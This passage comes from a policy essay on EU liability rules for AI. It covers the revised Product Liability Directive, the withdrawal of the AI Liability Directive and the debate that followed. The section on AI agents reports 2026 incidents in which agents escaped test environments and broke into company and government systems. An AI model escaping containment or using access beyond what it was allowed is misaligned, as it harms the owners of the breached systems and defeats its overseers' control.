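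They had firmer evidence on insurance than Mueller did. They cited a rough Commission estimate that covering standalone software, widening the types of damage and easing the burden of proof would raise companies' liability premiums by 25% on average. They expected the increase to vary widely between companies and argued that insurers would struggle to assess general-purpose software, such as word processors, because it has so many uses.

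Bauer and Sisto also argued that standalone software cannot physically act on people or property and does not pose the same risk of severe damage as physical goods. This is reasonable for a payroll program, but an app that miscalculates insulin doses can seriously injure a patient. They recommended limiting strict liability to critical software that could cause serious harm, which would have exempted most developers. But the directive already makes companies pay only when a defect causes one of the listed types of damage, which a defect in a payroll program will rarely do.

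They were more persuasive about proof. They called the proposed rules a "de facto reversal" of the burden of proof for many technology companies, and feared that defendants would settle weak claims to avoid disclosing trade secrets. The final law includes the reciprocal disclosure they wanted. It also lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software waive, by contract, its right to recover compensation from that company. The injured person can still sue both.

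The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected from the other side. Shrishak (2023), in *Product Liability Directive*, welcomed the coverage of software and the open-source exemption but called the political agreement of December 2023 "a lost opportunity" because victims still had to prove their case. Shrishak argued that without the AI Liability Directive, people harmed by AI would depend entirely on national courts' willingness to presume a defect or a causal link. This understates the help in the final text, which also gives claimants a right to evidence and requires courts to apply the presumptions when the conditions are met. But courts still decide when proof is excessively difficult, and they may be strict.

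Shrishak also criticised the development risk defence. AI companies hold much of the data and computing power needed for safety research, and defects that nobody looks for are harder to discover, so the defence could reward companies for doing less of this research. The directive's objective standard stops a company from relying on its own ignorance when the knowledge is available elsewhere, but it does not help if only the companies can do the research.

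### Which countries are ready?

At least four of the 27 member states had passed laws implementing the directive by early December 2026. A late-summer count by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), listed Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The total may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands already had bills in parliament at the time of Reed Smith's count.

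Austria is among the countries running late. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so a pedestrian injured in Vienna might have to rely on Austria's older rules until parliament acts.

The rules will also differ between countries that do adopt them. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumptions. Reed Smith noted that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Governments do have some freedom over the development risk defence. Finland plans to keep excluding it, while Germany retains it except for genetically engineered products.

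## 2025 to 2026: the withdrawal and the renewed dispute

After the revised Product Liability Directive passed, opponents of the AI Liability Directive could argue that the EU no longer needed it. On 28 January 2025, AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies in Europe, joined other industry associations in asking lawmakers to drop the proposal. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) argued that the new product law already extended liability to AI, and that a second, overlapping set of rules would hinder innovation and disrupt established business practices. In 2021 the Center had opposed extending product liability to software, which industry groups now cited as a reason to abandon the AI Liability Directive.

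Two weeks later, on 11 February, the Commission published its work programme for the year and listed the directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called this a surprise move and counted 37 withdrawals in total. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. Reed Smith quoted it as adding that it would assess whether to put forward another proposal or choose "another type of approach".

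The proposal was still pending, because the Commission had only announced its intention to withdraw it within six months, as the legal news site Mondaq reported. Parliament's committees disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The Legal Affairs Committee, where Axel Voss led the work, had held a hearing on 30 January and planned a draft report for June 2025, a committee vote for January 2026 and a full Parliament vote for February. In May 2025 the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, which had only an advisory role, called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in a notice in the EU's Official Journal dated 6 October 2025.

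### Deadlock, competitiveness or American pressure?

The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Parliament and the Council had never negotiated over the directive, since neither had settled its position, but the prediction was plausible. Bird & Bird described a general lack of interest among governments since 2022, with diplomats expressing indifference. The main contrary sign was that Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had said it wanted to continue the work. In October 2026 Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council".

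Competitiveness policy probably mattered too. The Commission presented the whole 2025 programme as a way to make the EU more competitive, secure and resilient. Because it wanted fewer rules, it had little reason to spend years persuading indifferent governments to accept this one.

The evidence for American pressure is weaker. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European tech regulation at the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, linked the withdrawal to his criticism and wrote that the Commission had "added" the directive to its withdrawal list in the final programme. If "added" means that earlier drafts did not include it, the decision came late, which would also explain the surprise. But a late decision could equally have followed the industry appeal in January.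 *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, accepted that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but noted that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. American pressure may have affected the timing, but it is not needed to explain the withdrawal.

The Center is not known to have publicly welcomed the withdrawal, and there is no known evidence that it influenced the decision. The withdrawal gave the Center part of what it had asked for in 2021, since the EU would not bind member states to new rules on proof in fault-based claims. But Mueller had also favoured a nonbinding recommendation for targeted changes to national rules on proof, and the Commission did not replace the directive with one.

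### What the remaining laws leave out

Reed Smith thought ordinary national liability law and the revised Product Liability Directive should be enough. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights nonprofit unconnected to the Center, disagreed and called the withdrawal a "significant setback" for victims. Its European counsel, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, told journalists that harms from AI are "notoriously difficult to prove" because the systems are complex and opaque, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*.

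Two weeks after the announcement, CEPS made the most specific case that gaps remained, naming three kinds of harm that it said neither the revised directive nor national law could satisfactorily resolve: discrimination by a hiring tool, a fatal error by a medical diagnosis system and defamation by generative AI. Applying both EU texts to an example of each harm gives mixed results.

| Example | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive, had it passed |
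|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects an applicant because of her age | No claim | Disclosure and a presumption of causality, if the software made the decision |
| Diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies | The manufacturer is strictly liable if the software was defective | Help with proof in fault-based claims, including against the hospital, unless a doctor made the decision |
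| A chatbot falsely tells clients that an accountant is a convicted fraudster | Usually no claim | Normally no disclosure, and a presumption only if causation was excessively difficult to prove |

CEPS was wrong to treat the medical case as a complete gap, because the patient's family could sue the manufacturer under the revised directive. A claim against the hospital would depend on national law.

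The defamation case falls outside product liability unless the accountant suffers a medically recognised psychological injury. But the AI Liability Directive would have done little to fill this gap. A general chatbot would not normally have counted as a high-risk system, so the accountant could not have used the disclosure rules. She would also have had to prove on her own that the false statement made her lose clients.

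Discrimination is the best of the three examples, because product liability does not cover it and the withdrawn directive would have helped with proof. The EU's equal treatment directive of 2000 already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but it mainly helps her against the employer. To get compensation from the company that trained the software on poor data, she has to rely on national liability law and prove, without the withdrawn directive's presumption, that the data led to her rejection.

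The AI Act does not solve her problem either. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, pointed out that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. A regulator could fine the software provider for neglecting its data, and the applicant would receive nothing. The Act could still help her, because a duty to keep records creates evidence and a regulator may find a breach that she could not. But EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so until they apply, even a revived AI Liability Directive could not rely on breaches of them.

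### The cost of 27 national laws

Another objection to the withdrawal concerns its effect on businesses. In *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, Nannini argues that removing harmonised liability rules increases complexity because companies have to deal with 27 national regimes, and that startups and other small firms bear a disproportionate share of the burden. If this is right, the Center's assumption that new liability rules discourage innovation could be backwards for some of the companies it wants to help.

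Small firms might suffer more. A company in Porto with nine employees that sells hiring software in Portugal, Germany and Ireland, for example, would need to know what counts as fault in each country, how certain a judge must be and what evidence a court can order it to produce. The legal advice costs roughly the same whether the company has 20 customers or 20,000, so a large competitor can spread the expense across many more customers.

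Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used similar reasoning to defend the AI Act at the Paris summit. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she said that the Act provided one set of safety rules "instead of 27 different national regulations", and promised in the same speech to cut red tape. The Commission dropped the liability proposal in its work programme that day.

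The withdrawal did not create fragmentation, because the directive had never taken effect. The Porto company faced the same national laws before and after February 2025. It lost the prospect of more uniform rules on evidence and causation. Even under the directive, the company would still have needed advice in all three countries, because the proposal left most other liability law to the member states.

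The size of the lost benefit is also uncertain, because the Commission's 2022 market estimate relied on a study of a different package of reforms. Showing that the withdrawal hurt small firms would require data on how much they spend on advice about national liability laws, or how many stay out of a foreign market because of its liability law. Nannini's argument is a stronger case for a broader and more uniform law than for the one the Commission withdrew.

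### Strict liability for high-risk systems

In July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal but before it was final, a study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, as Oberschelp de Meneses of the law firm Covington reported. Parliament had already called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems in a 2020 resolution, drafted by Voss and adopted before the Commission made any proposal.

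Under such a rule, the rejected applicant would not have to prove that the provider breached a legal duty, although she would still have to prove her damage and its connection to the software. The trial would be simpler, but a company might have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

In 2021 the Center had accepted a nonbinding recommendation on strict liability for uses such as autonomous vehicles. The AI Act's high-risk category is much wider and includes hiring software, which can damage someone's career but is unlikely to endanger the public as a driverless lorry might. A binding rule for the whole category would therefore go well beyond what the Center had accepted.

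Voss's party, the centre-right European People's Party, includes some of the strongest opponents of new AI rules, but support for liability legislation continued in his office. His digital policy adviser, Zenner, writing in a personal capacity for the Center for European Policy Analysis, called a clear liability framework "the largest missing piece" in effective European regulation. He also argued that developers are usually best placed to manage the overall risk.

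### AI agents reopen the debate

In the summer of 2026, a series of accidents gave supporters of liability rules new examples. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI.

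The European Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October, and much of the debate was about the withdrawn directive. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a mistake and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. *S&Ds on AI governance*, a press release from the Socialists and Democrats the same day, began with a June incident in which an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal. It then mentioned a cyberattack on hundreds of French supermarkets, without indicating that AI was responsible.

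Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted more than the old directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that she compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and called for a liability act that would cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, disagreed and said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet when European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

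The parties that support von der Leyen were therefore split, but Voss did not fit the division between left and right. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, he proposed an international inspection system with compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements. A few days earlier, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had named Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak among the members who thought that the incidents had exposed gaps in the law. Uuk was speaking in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

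The incidents expose a gap, but the 2022 proposal would have been a poor way to close it. If an agent escaped during a laboratory's internal test and wiped the servers of a hosting company in Leipzig, the revised Product Liability Directive would not help the company, because it excludes property and data used only for work and because the laboratory had not put the agent on the market. The company would have to sue under national law and show that the laboratory had been careless.

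The AI Liability Directive would have left that burden largely in place. A general-purpose agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the company could not have used Article 3 to obtain the laboratory's test plans and security records. Article 4 could have helped connect the carelessness to the agent's behaviour, but only if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove. In a breakout, the company most needs evidence of what went wrong, and the link may be fairly clear once it has that evidence.

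Parliament's 2024 impact assessment proposed extending the directive to general-purpose and other "high-impact" AI systems, which would have dealt with part of this problem. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing also fits the recent incidents better than reviving the directive unchanged would.

Members of Parliament cannot introduce such a law themselves, since in almost all cases only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Síkela defended the withdrawal in the October debate, saying that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. The week before, at a summit in Dublin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had argued that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. In February 2025 the Commission had cited only deadlock and had left room for a new proposal. Its representatives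 now also cited the laws already in force. There was no known replacement proposal by early December 2026.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, and by October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. An investigation could lead to fines or better safeguards, but it would not compensate anyone for the damage, so Benifei's objection still applies.

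American politics had also changed since Vance's speech. Van Sparrentak urged the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump, but the Trump administration had itself embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Neither the administration nor Altman was endorsing the European directive, and Washington might still object to European courts ordering American companies to pay. But it had become harder to argue that only the industry's opponents wanted AI liability rules.

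### The Center in 2026

The Center has no known position on reviving the directive. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, which the Center published in September 2026, Daniel Castro argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no empirical basis. He accepted that other risks are real, including agents that find ways around restrictions, and wrote that they "warrant serious investment in security, testing, monitoring, and accountability". Accountability could include liability to victims, but it could also mean audits or incident reports.

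Patrick Grady addressed liability more directly two weeks later in the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026). He argued that Europe should try to lead in open models, which outside developers can download and adapt, and listed liability among the first issues the EU should address to support them. The open-source exemption in the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover commercial activity. A company such as Mistral, the French developer that Grady cites as one of Europe's key players, could therefore be liable for a defective model that it gives away as part of its business.
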